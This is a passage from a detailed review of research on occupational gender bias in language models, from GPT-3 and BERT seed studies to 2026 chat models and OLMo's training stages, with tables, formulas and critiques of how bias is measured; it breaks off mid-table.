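OpenAI tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Given openings such as "The detective was a", the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83 percent of 388 occupations. On Winogender, GPT-3 was the only model size tested that was more accurate with "she" than with "he" when the pronoun referred to the person with the job, at 81.7 against 76.7 percent. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that larger models are more robust where bias could cause errors. That evidence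 is thin, because Winogender has 720 sentences and only about 120 count toward each of these figures, so the difference comes to six sentences.

The 83 percent may also partly reflect a general preference for male words, regardless of the job. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, corrected for this. They had models fill the blank in "___ worked as a [job]" and compared each pronoun's probability with its probability when the job was blank too. For a job that mostly men do, the score is

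$$\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{job})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{blank})}-\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{job})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{blank})}$$

and for a job that mostly women do, the pronouns change places. In both families they tested this way, RoBERTa and Google's T5, the average score rose with size. The share of jobs with a stereotypical score rose in T5 but stayed the same in RoBERTa. Size therefore strengthened RoBERTa's associations without giving more of them a stereotypical direction.

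Tal and colleagues also trained models to work out whom the pronoun refers to in Winogender sentences, adding a third family, Microsoft's DeBERTa. They counted a gender error when changing only the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of all their errors followed the stereotype, such as taking "she" to mean the client when it meant the engineer.

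| Model | Stereotypical, percent of all errors | Anti-stereotypical, percent of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 17 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 29 | 3 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 41 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11 | 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21 | 1 |
| T5-base | 9 | 7 |
| T5-large | 15 | 5 |
| T5-3B | 16 | 1 |

Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. However, these figures are shares of each model's errors, and larger models make fewer errors. Suppose that DeBERTa-base made 100 errors and DeBERTa-xlarge made 30. Stereotypical errors would fall from 17 to 12, although their share more than doubled. Someone using the model to interpret text would be better off with the larger one.

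The cleanest comparison of sizes is in *Pythia* (2023), for which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained eight sizes of a left-to-right model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. The effect of size on bias depended on the test. The larger models were more biased about gender on a corrected version of CrowS-Pairs, but Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models are less stereotyped on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns.

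### The same BERT, trained 25 times

Software fills a model with random numbers before training begins, and it shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines both, and developers usually train and release a large model with only one seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-base 25 times on books and Wikipedia, changing only the seed.

The researchers added a small classifier to each copy to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They trained the classifier five times per copy, then tested it on Winogender's 60 occupations. They scored how differently the system treated male and female pronouns for each occupation, and calculated the correlation between these scores and the occupations' gender statistics from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A correlation of 0 means the scores are unrelated to the actual share of men and women in each occupation,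 and a correlation of 1 means they follow it exactly.

The copies were about equally good at the task, with an accuracy of 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2 points. Their bias correlations were all positive but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher who tested only one copy could have reported almost no occupational bias or a strong one, depending on the copy.

Some of the variation could have come from the added classifier, so Sellam and colleagues averaged the five results for each copy, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11. Averages of five results drawn at random from all the copies varied by only ±0.05. The seed used to train BERT itself must therefore account for most of the spread.

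They then trained 25 classifiers on each of five copies. The correlation was 0.57 for the copy with seed 1 and 0.37 for the copy with seed 0 (p = 0.009). That p-value is probably too low, because they chose this pair after seed 1 had already stood out from the other four. The wider spread across 25 copies doesn't depend on that choice.

The study also shows how easily comparing single models can mislead. Sellam and colleagues gave each copy some extra training on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns, which is meant to weaken job stereotypes. On average, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Comparing each copy before and after this training made the improvement clear. If someone had instead compared one treated copy with an unrelated untreated one, the treated copy would have looked more biased about one time in seven, assuming treated copies vary about as much as untreated ones.

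Even 25 copies may not be enough to detect a smaller effect. Copies trained on the swapped text from the beginning averaged 0.19, compared with 0.26 for those that received it only at the end. Sellam and colleagues tested this difference by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the occupations, with replacement, and recalculating it. The p-value was 0.13, so chance could explain the gap. If they had resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005 and they would probably have reported a real difference. The small number of occupations limits the precision of such tests, however many models researchers train.

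The BERT-base model that Google released is also just one copy, and an unusual one. It did better than all 25 new copies on one language task and worse than all of them on another, partly because of small differences in training. Most studies of BERT use this copy, but Sellam and colleagues did not compare its gender bias with that of the new copies.

### Changing the training text

Comparing two models trained on different corpora has the same weakness as comparing GPT-2 with XLNet, because the corpora differ in many ways. Biderman and colleagues instead changed one feature of a single corpus. They repeated the final part of Pythia's training from a saved checkpoint, using the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for the last 7 percent of training in four model sizes, and for the last 21 percent in the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

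Stereotyped answers on WinoBias fell in all four models, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, though less steadily, and general language ability hardly declined. This is good evidence that the training text causes at least part of the bias, and that a small fraction of that text can change the result.

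It is less clear that the models lost their job associations. The swap made feminine pronouns more common with every job, including those already linked to women. If the WinoBias items are balanced by gender, a model that always answered "her" would get about half of them right, and a score of 50 percent counts as unbiased. Part of the fall could therefore come from a general shift towards "her". That shift can't fully explain the result for the largest model, which ended up below 50 percent.

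*NorBench* (2023), a collection of tests for Norwegian models, compares versions of one model design, NorBERT3-base, trained on different Norwegian corpora. It measures them against real employment figures, the kind of test described in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023). The scores seem to be the percentage of all tested occupations that a model places correctly in each category, so a higher score means a closer match with the workforce.

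| Model | Occupations dominated by women | Occupations dominated by men |
|---|---|---|
| NorBERT3-base, standard mixture | 33.2 | 5.0 |
| NorBERT3-base, web pages only | 33.3 | 5.4 |
| NorBERT3-base, newspapers only | 28.8 | 18.4 |
| NorBERT3-base, Wikipedia only | 25.9 | 22.0 |
| NorT5-small | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| NorT5-base | 17.0 | 26.5 |
| NorT5-large | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.5 | 32.0 |

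On this reading, the model trained on web pages links most occupations to women, while the one trained on Wikipedia is more even. Multilingual BERT, which Google trained on text in many languages, links most occupations to men. So models that complete the same sentences can differ even in which gender they lean towards overall.

The NorT5 rows are a reason to be cautious about attributing differences in scores to the corpus. The small and large versions have identical scores, but the base version, which lies between them in size, is 26.5 points higher on male occupations. Neither size nor corpus explains that very well. It could be an accident of one training run, and if so, the 17-point gap between Wikipedia and web pages could be one too. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether these differences are accidental.

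Comparisons across languages are even harder to interpret. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (Öztürk, Nedelchev and colleagues, 2023) translated StereoSet into German, French, Spanish and Turkish, mostly by machine, and tested versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Models trained only on English showed the strongest bias, and Turkish models the weakest. But online workers in the United States had written the original items, so a Turkish model could score low because it had learned fewer stereotypes or because it had learned Turkish ones that the test doesn't contain. Translation may also have made some items less natural.

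Öztürk and colleagues also found mistakes in StereoSet's scoring. Nadeem and colleagues had tried to score GPT-2 on pairs of sentences by probability alone, dividing the probability of the second sentence by that of the first, which ignores any connection between the two. This worked badly, so they relied on an added classifier instead. With a corrected calculation, Öztürk and colleagues got satisfactory results from GPT-2 without the classifier, which removes one of the differences in how StereoSet treated its models.

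*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) applies the one-factor approach to newer models. It asks five models from Meta's Llama family and its offshoots to recommend jobs, while varying the person's pronouns and country of origin. One of them, Latxa, is Llama 2 with further training on Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, so comparing it with plain Llama 2 isolates the effect of the extra training. The study also compares Llama 2 with Alpaca to measure the effect of training on instructions. That difference may partly reflect the base models, because Stanford built the original Alpaca on the first Llama and released it several months before Llama 2 came out.

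### Changing the wording or the measure

Unlike the studies so far, which changed the model, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) kept the same models and reworded the templates by hand without altering their meaning. Across four tasks, the measured bias fell by as much as 81 percent, in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rose by as much as 162 percent, in filling blanks. Rewording alone can therefore make a model appear 2.6 times as biased, though these are the extremes and most rewordings presumably had smaller effects.

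Adding a single word can matter as much. In the GPT-3 test, the average logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability was −1.11 for openings such as "The detective was a". If these are natural logarithms, male words were about three times as likely as female ones. For "The competent detective was a", the average was −2.14, which makes male words about 8.5 times as likely. With "incompetent", it was −1.15, almost the same as without an adjective. Unlike Seshadri and colleagues' rewordings, adding an adjective changes the meaning, and the difference between the two adjectives is itself a stereotype. Even so, any figure for GPT-3's male lean applies only to the wording used to measure it.

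One response is to use real sentences instead of invented ones. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) collects sentences about occupations from Wikipedia and compares them with templates as prompts for GPT-2. Real sentences are closer to the text a model processes in use and don't depend on one researcher's phrasing. But they contain other clues about gender, and they reflect Wikipedia's conventions for describing people. They would also have a drawback for comparing GPT-2 with XLNet, because XLNet was trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 was not.

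The scoring method can also change which model looks more biased. BERT and RoBERTa don't naturally assign a probability to a phrase of several words, so Vig and colleagues tried six ways of calculating one, and BERT-large's WinoBias score ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across them. With one method, RoBERTa-base scored 0.81 and RoBERTa-large 0.40, so the smaller model looked more biased. Adding only the markers for the start and end of a text changed those scores to 0.40 and 0.99, which made the larger model look more biased.

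The ranking of GPT-2 and XLNet also changes from test to test. The table compares GPT-2 small with XLNet-base, assuming that Kirk and colleagues used the base version of XLNet.

| Test | GPT-2 small | XLNet-base | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, professions, one sentence (percent stereotyped) | 61.3 | 55.3 | GPT-2 |
| StereoSet, professions, two sentences (percent stereotyped) | 53.2 | 54.2 | nearly equal |
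| Vig and colleagues, WinoBias | 0.25 | 0.33 | XLNet |
| Vig and colleagues, Winogender | 0.14 | 0.20 | XLNet |
| Vig and colleagues, professions | 112 | 0.7 | GPT-2 |
| Kirk and colleagues, top five jobs for women (percent of answers) | 41 | 54 | XLNet |

GPT-2 shows clearly more bias than XLNet on two tests, but XLNet handled both badly, so they are not a safe basis for calling it less biased. The tests on which XLNet shows more bias are weakened by filtering or blank answers. There is also no reason to expect a model that names few jobs for women to resolve pronouns by stereotype.

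### How large a gap has to be

The MultiBERTs give a rough idea of how much two models can differ by chance. If ±0.11 is the standard deviation of the bias correlation across seeds, the difference between two randomly chosen copies has a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.16. About one pair in twenty would then differ by more than 0.30, although the two copies have the same design, size and training text. Training several copies of each model and comparing the averages lowers the threshold:

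$$\text{gap}=1.96\times 0.11\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

| Copies of each model (n) | Gap that chance would exceed 5 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.06 |

These thresholds are minimums because they ignore the uncertainty from having only 60 occupations. They also apply only to BERT-base and this correlation. A larger model might vary less, and 0.30 cannot be converted into a percentage of maids or a StereoSet score. Comparisons on other measures need their own repeated runs.

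Such a test is feasible for GPT-2. Sellam and colleagues mention a project called Mistral, which released ten GPT-2 models in 2021. Running Kirk and colleagues' prompts on the models of the same size would show how much the share of maids or the number of jobs varies between training runs.

Until then, only large gaps between GPT-2 and XLNet deserve much attention. The 21-point gap in maids would be within the range of chance only if the standard deviation across seeds were at least 7.6 points, which seems unlikely because GPT-2's entire share is 6 percent. XLNet's share is also 4.5 times GPT-2's, a bigger ratio than the largest increase Seshadri and colleagues produced by rewording, though they measured other kinds of bias. The gap in maids is therefore probably a real difference between these two models under these prompts. Smaller gaps could easily result from chance in training or from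 the wording of the prompts.

Even when chance is ruled out, a difference between two models may come from confounding factors rather than architecture. No gap between the released versions of GPT-2 and XLNet, however large, could therefore show that the order of prediction affects job stereotypes. To test that, researchers would have to train both designs on the same text, with the same tokens and number of parameters, using several seeds for each. They would also have to check that the difference survives rewording. With ten copies of each design, a gap of a little over 0.10 in the bias correlation would then be worth taking seriously.

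## 2023 to 2026: job stereotypes compared across chat models

For most chat models, researchers cannot run the experiment that would separate the effects of design from those of training text, because developers usually keep the training corpus private and release only one copy of the model. Researchers have instead given the same prompts to many finished models. The prompts have also changed, because an assistant can do more than continue a sentence. It can answer a question, suggest jobs for a friend or write a story.

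When the prompt states a person's gender, chat models link jobs to men and women in much the same way as older models did. When the prompt leaves the gender open, many chat models make most characters women, even in some male-dominated jobs, though seldom in manual ones.

### Who was late, the doctor or the nurse?

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four publicly available models from 2023, which they did not name. They wrote 15 new sentences instead of using the existing WinoBias ones, which the models had probably seen in training. Each sentence paired a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". They then asked each model who was late, though "she" could refer to either person.

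Each sentence had four versions, which separate stereotyping from other ways of choosing:

| Sentence | Always picks the less powerful person | Always picks the first person | Follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phoned nurse, "she" | nurse | doctor | nurse |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "she" | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Doctor phoned nurse, "he" | nurse | doctor | doctor |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "he" | nurse | nurse | doctor |

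Only in the last column does the answer change with the pronoun. The researchers ran all 60 sentences three times on each model.

The models chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the male one when the pronoun was "she", and the male job 3.4 times as often as the female one when it was "he". They pointed out the ambiguity in only 5 percent of answers. If that rate was the same for both pronouns, the split between the stereotypical job and the other job was about 83 to 12 percent for "she" and 73 to 22 percent for "he". When names indicated gender, as in sentences about "John, the nurse" and "Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right name at least 97 percent of the time.

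Kotek and colleagues found no difference in the size of the skew among the four models, so both its direction and its size seem consistent across them. But without the models' names, nobody can tell whether they were independent or closely related.

They also compared the models' choices with US employment figures and with ratings of how male or female people think each job is. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46. They conclude that the models' choices match people's beliefs more closely than actual employment. The result for "he" supports this, but the difference of 0.03 for "she" means little with only 30 jobs.

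Their claim that the models amplify stereotypes about women's jobs is harder to assess. They base it on the models choosing mostly female jobs for "she" more often than women's share of those jobs, and mostly male jobs less often. Suppose women are 90 percent of nurses and 40 percent of doctors. Someone who knew only these figures would take "she" to be the nurse 90/(90 + 40) = 69 percent of the time and the doctor 31 percent, which matches neither share. The models may well exaggerate the stereotypes, but this comparison can't show by how much.

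The models' explanations did not reliably account for their choices. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. A model chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she", and both times it gave the reason that the noun it chose was the closest. Another answer suggested that "he" might be a fashion model's husband rather than the fashion model. One model called the sentences ambiguous in over 80 percent of its explanations, although it had picked one person in over 99 percent of its first answers.

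### Job advice by gender and nationality

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) and Meta's LLaMA 65B to suggest jobs for a friend in the United States who had just lost one. The prompt used a pronoun to indicate the friend's gender and mentioned that the friend might have to return to a particular country. The researchers used 19 countries, a baseline that named no country, and three wordings, with 50 answers for each combination.

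ChatGPT and LLaMA both suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as electrician, plumber and welder more often to men, but the size of the bias differed. For a group of jobs that included driving, warehouse work and deliveries, the gap between men and women in ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points with two of the three wordings. No gap in LLaMA reached 10 points.

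LLaMA isn't necessarily less biased, however. It is a base model, and it produced 6,106 different job titles, including "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess", while ChatGPT produced 614. Random answers shrink any gap between groups, much as they may have lowered XLNet's score on StereoSet.

Both models gave noticeably different answers for Mexicans. ChatGPT included software and engineering jobs in below 15 percent of its answers for Mexicans with all three wordings, but in over 90 percent of its answers for every other nationality with two of them. In both models, the median pay they gave was also lowest for the jobs they suggested to Mexicans.

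In ChatGPT's baseline, where the prompt named no country, the median pay was $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, much closer to the roughly $30,000 for Mexicans than to the $85,000 or more for everyone else. One possible reason is that ChatGPT assumed a friend who must leave the country if they can't find a job was a skilled worker on a visa, unless the friend was Mexican. That would still be a stereotype, but a different one from lowering the pay for Mexicans. This explanation doesn't fit LLaMA, because its baseline was in the normal range and Mexico was still lowest.

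ChatGPT's answers may also show an interaction between nationality and gender. The model suggested software and engineering jobs about equally to men and women of every nationality except Mexican. Among Mexicans, it suggested these jobs more often, and sometimes only, to women. Being Mexican therefore seems to have reduced these suggestions more for men than for women. But there were at most 15 such answers in 100, so the pattern may rest on a handful of answers, and Salinas and colleagues did not estimate interaction effects statistically. They describe no matching exception in LLaMA, so the result shared by both models concerns only nationality. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* later applied the same three prompts to 25 countries and translated them into Spanish and German.

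### English and Italian

Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Unfair*, also stated the person's gender, but they specified the job as well and looked at what models wrote about that person. They had nine open models continue sentences such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are", with "he", "she" or "they" as the pronoun. In Italian, they used feminine, masculine and neutral job titles. The models included base and tuned versions from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

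Two annotators read 4,500 of the completions. In English, texts about women used more language of warmth and cooperation in almost every model, and nearly all remarks about physical appearance were about women. Tuned models used more language of competence and ambition for women than base models did, and words such as "mother" and "wife" were mostly no longer among their most typical words for women. In Italian, the tuned models used less language of competence and ambition for women than the base models did. Casula and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate their post-training on English.

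The models also changed the gender given in the prompt in 0.33 percent of English completions and 36.6 percent of Italian ones. Most of these changes turned women or gender-neutral subjects into men, and none changed the gender of a man. Vocabulary explains some of the changes, since many feminine job titles are rare in Italian, and in English the annotators counted "she aspires to be a foreman" as a change of gender.

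French has a similar masculine default. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) gave six models everyday instructions without masculine generics, which are masculine nouns used for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. About 28 percent of the answers contained some anyway. The count includes nouns for people in general as well as for workers. The masculine plural is also a grammatical convention, so a model could use it constantly and still make most of its fictional plumbers women.

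### More women in the stories

ChatGPT showed an early sign of that pattern in Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024). When asked to write about a day in the life of people in 66 jobs, it made 66 percent of the main characters women.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, extended the test to ten models and 106 jobs. They asked for the opening of a story and the main character's full name, but did not mention gender. Each model wrote 75 stories per job. A program inferred each character's gender from the name, and its results matched human labels for 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

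All ten models wrote about women more often than expected from women's share of the US workforce. The table shows the average gap across jobs, in percentage points, and how well each model's ranking of jobs agrees with workforce data and with people's ratings from a 2003 study.

| Model | Women above US share (points) | Kendall's tau with US workforce | Kendall's tau with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
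| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Across the ten models, at least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 of the jobs, while men reached that level in only five. Ranked by share of women, the jobs are still in broadly the same order as in the real workforce. The tau of 0.6 means that 80 percent of job pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Kirk and colleagues found a similar tau, 0.628, for GPT-2 with other jobs and prompts.

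The size of a model's tilt towards women varies separately from how conventional its ranking is. Gemma 2 9B has one of the largest tilts and a fairly typical ranking, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has one of the smaller tilts and by far the least conventional ranking.

Every model matches the ratings more closely than it matches the employment figures, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes more than reality. This is plausible, but the employment figures are coarser than the ratings. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one employment figure, which could lower a model's agreement with the employment data regardless of what it had learned.

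The table doesn't compare the models with each other, though it sets a minimum for how far they must agree. If two models each put few job pairs in a different order from the ratings, they can't differ much between themselves. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau_{AB}\ge\tau_{A}+\tau_{B}-1$$

where the values on the right are each model's agreement with the ratings. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2, which come from different companies, the minimum is 0.74 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.44. At least 72 percent of job pairs are therefore in the same order in both. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the minimum is only 0.03, so their rankings could be nearly unrelated, although their actual agreement may be much higher.

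Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the tilt, partly because GPT-2 XL made 82 percent of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so comparing successive versions of one model is a better test.

In the master's thesis *A Tale as Old as Time* (2025), Timoleon compared several models with Swiss employment figures and also found a skew towards female characters when the prompt left the gender open. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak report this result in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026).

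### How every job can gain women and keep its place

A general tilt towards women and a stereotyped ranking are compatible. If a model's answers were consistent across prompts, the rules of probability would give

$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{job})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{job})}=\frac{P(\text{job}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{job}\mid\text{man})}\times\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}$$

Researchers measure the left side when the model assumes the gender. They measure the first ratio on the right when the prompt states the gender, for example by comparing completions of "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a". The last ratio is the general tilt, or how readily the model writes about a woman whatever the job. Kirk and colleagues couldn't have detected such a tilt in GPT-2, because they chose how many prompts were about women.

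Suppose equal numbers of men and women work in a country, and a model has learned that country's job associations exactly. The model also has a general tilt of 3, meaning it multiplies the odds of a woman by 3 in every job. If 40 percent of lawyers are women, the model raises the odds from 40/60 to 120/60, a share of 67 percent.

| Job | Women in the workforce (percent) | Women in the model's stories (percent) |
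|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 96 |
| Teacher | 75 | 90 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 67 |
| Engineer | 20 | 43 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 25 |

The share of women rises in every job, from an average of 47 percent to 64 percent, and most lawyers are now women. But the ranking of jobs by share of women is unchanged, so Kendall's tau between the two columns is 1. The average distance from an even split only falls from 29 percentage points to 27, so a bias score based on that distance would hardly reflect the shift toward women.

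Real models don't apply the same factor to every job. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) tested four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Gemini's stories, 1 percent of software engineers were men, compared with 80 percent in US data, which multiplies the odds that an engineer is a woman by about 400. For chief executives, who were 6 percent men in the stories and 69 percent in the data, the factor is about 35. But butchers, farmers, firefighters and construction workers remained 95 to 100 percent male in most cases. Software engineers in the stories were about as likely as nurses to be women, which may help explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rank agreement in the ten-model test.

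The difference seems to be between professional and manual work. In Spillner's stories, too, blue-collar jobs mostly stayed male, while doctors, scientists and attorneys became strongly female. Gadhia and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 3, an open model family. For the same job, describing the worker as having a university degree doubled the odds that the model would write about a woman. "Same stereotypes" therefore fits the manual and caring jobs at the two ends of the ranking, but fits the professions in between less well.

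*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a smaller gender imbalance in characters that four models created for 41 jobs. Women were modestly over-represented on average, and men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Compared with US workers, White characters were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black characters by 9, while Hispanic characters were over-represented by 17 points and Asian characters by 12. Among the biologists Mistral created, Asian characters were over-represented by 87 points.

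These four differences add up to −11 points rather than zero, probably because the US figures count some workers as both White and Hispanic. That double counting would explain part of the White shortfall, but not the shortage of Black characters.

Models can include a larger share of women and still describe them differently from men. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 write biographies and character sketches for 63 jobs. On average, women outnumbered men even in male-dominated jobs, especially in the newer models. The researchers then identified the words that distinguished the women from the men. For GPT-4o mini's engineers, these included "empowered" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men.

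The study also compared these words with those from prompts that stated the gender. GPT-4o mini's descriptions of women were more alike with and without a stated gender than GPT-3.5's were, so the newer model introduced more women unprompted but also described them in more gendered terms.

Gadhia and colleagues ran prompts that stated gender and prompts that did not on OLMo 3, and compared how post-training had changed the narratives about men and women. On four of six measures, including sentiment and how varied the stories were, the gender differences in those changes depended on which kind of prompt was used, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds as interchangeable.

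### Ten models from nine companies

All the models in these story tests now have successors. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested newer models, released between April 2025 and June 2026. Its two tasks aren't about jobs, so the results can't show whether the gender skew in job stories persists. They do show how much current models agree on other questions about gender.

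In the first task, the model read a sentence in a child's style, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and had to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Half of the 40 sentences were stereotypically feminine and half masculine, and six stated the gender as a check. In the second task, the model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

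The second column below combines the published error rates for feminine and masculine sentences into the overall share of girls, counting non-binary answers as half. A figure of 50 means no overall lean toward girls or boys. The last two columns show the average ratings for abuse.

| Model | Writers imagined as girls (percent) | Abuse of a woman | Abuse of a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
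| Grok 4.1 Fast | 51 | 5.32 | 7.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 36 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 38 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 4.79 | 5.06 |

Two models leaned significantly towards girls and three towards boys. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant without the sentences that stated the gender. Eight of the ten models showed a significant gender difference in at least one task. Bolzoni and Capraro conclude that gender bias is common but varies in direction and strength.

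The disagreement about direction comes entirely from the first task. In the second, all seven models that treated men and women differently rated harming a man as more acceptable than harming a woman, although for Mistral the difference was significant only for torture. For abuse, the gap ranged from a fraction of a point in Claude Fable 5 to six points in Qwen3.6, the largest the scale allows.

This seems to conflict with *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), which tested 12 models from six companies and, as Bolzoni and Capraro describe it, found a consistent tendency to favour women over men. But Pikuliak used a broader set of tests, and an overall tendency may not appear in every test. Favouring women, for instance by protecting them from harm, is also different from assuming that an unknown person is female. The results from the moral dilemmas are consistent with Pikuliak's, but those from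 the children's sentences are not.

The four Google Gemini models in the job stories wrote about women 18 to 29 points more often than the US workforce would suggest, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed only 35 percent of the children's sentences to girls. Both the model and the task had changed, so the lean towards boys could be new or specific to sentences about toys and hobbies. Running the 106 job stories on Gemini 3.1 Pro would help distinguish these explanations.

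## 2024 to 2026: following job associations from training text to finished model

Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training had made chat models write about so many women. Researchers can check this on fully open models such as the OLMo family, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes OLMo's training corpus, the data for the later stages, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage.

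Two studies have traced job associations from training text to finished OLMo models. Both found that the models write about more women after post-training but still mostly write about men in manual jobs. The 2024 base model underrepresented women relative to the US workforce, while its successor overrepresented them.

### What open models make testable

OpenAI never released WebText, so Kirk and colleagues could compare GPT-2's job associations with the American workforce but not with the text GPT-2 had learned from. If GPT-2 overstated a link between women and nursing, they couldn't tell whether the corpus already overstated it or the model had added to it. Neither GPT-2 nor XLNet had gone through post-training, so studying them couldn't reveal how post-training affects job associations. The Pythia pronoun experiment had shown that changing the corpus changes the bias, but it also tested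 only the base model.

With OLMo, researchers can count how often each job appears near male and female words in the corpus, then count the same thing in the model's output after each stage of training. The design of the network stays the same throughout, so it can't explain a change from one stage to the next. The newer OLMo models have four stages:

1. Pretraining on the corpus produces the base model.
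2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on worked examples, each with an instruction and a good answer.
3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

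### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the first OLMo 7B with Dolma, its training corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents that mentioned it. They then looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "husband".

For the model's side of the comparison, they wrote 23 prompts that name a job but no gender. Thirteen were neutral, five described a capable worker and five an incompetent one. They collected 50 responses for each job and prompt at each of four sampling settings, or about a million per model. They tested the base model and two tuned versions. OLMo 7B SFT had supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo 7B Instruct also had DPO.

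Their measure of stereotypical association (STA) is the average distance between each job's gender split and a reference split. With two genders and an even split as the reference, it simplifies to

$$\text{STA}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left|\,p_o-0.5\,\right|,\qquad p_o=\frac{C_o(\text{female})}{C_o(\text{female})+C_o(\text{male})}$$

Here O is the set of jobs, and C_o counts the female or male words in texts that mention job o. The score is 0 if every job has an even split of female and male words, and 0.5 if every job has words of only one gender.

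Their other formula, for amplification, compares the model with its corpus:

$$\text{amplification}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(GP_o-TS_o\right)$$

GP_o is the percentage of the model's gendered responses about job o that are about women, and TS_o is the corresponding percentage in the training sample. The name is misleading, because a positive figure means only that women's share went up, which would weaken the stereotype for carpenters but strengthen it for nurses.

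| | STA | Change in women's share from Dolma (points) | Estimated average share of women (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | | 25 to 34 |
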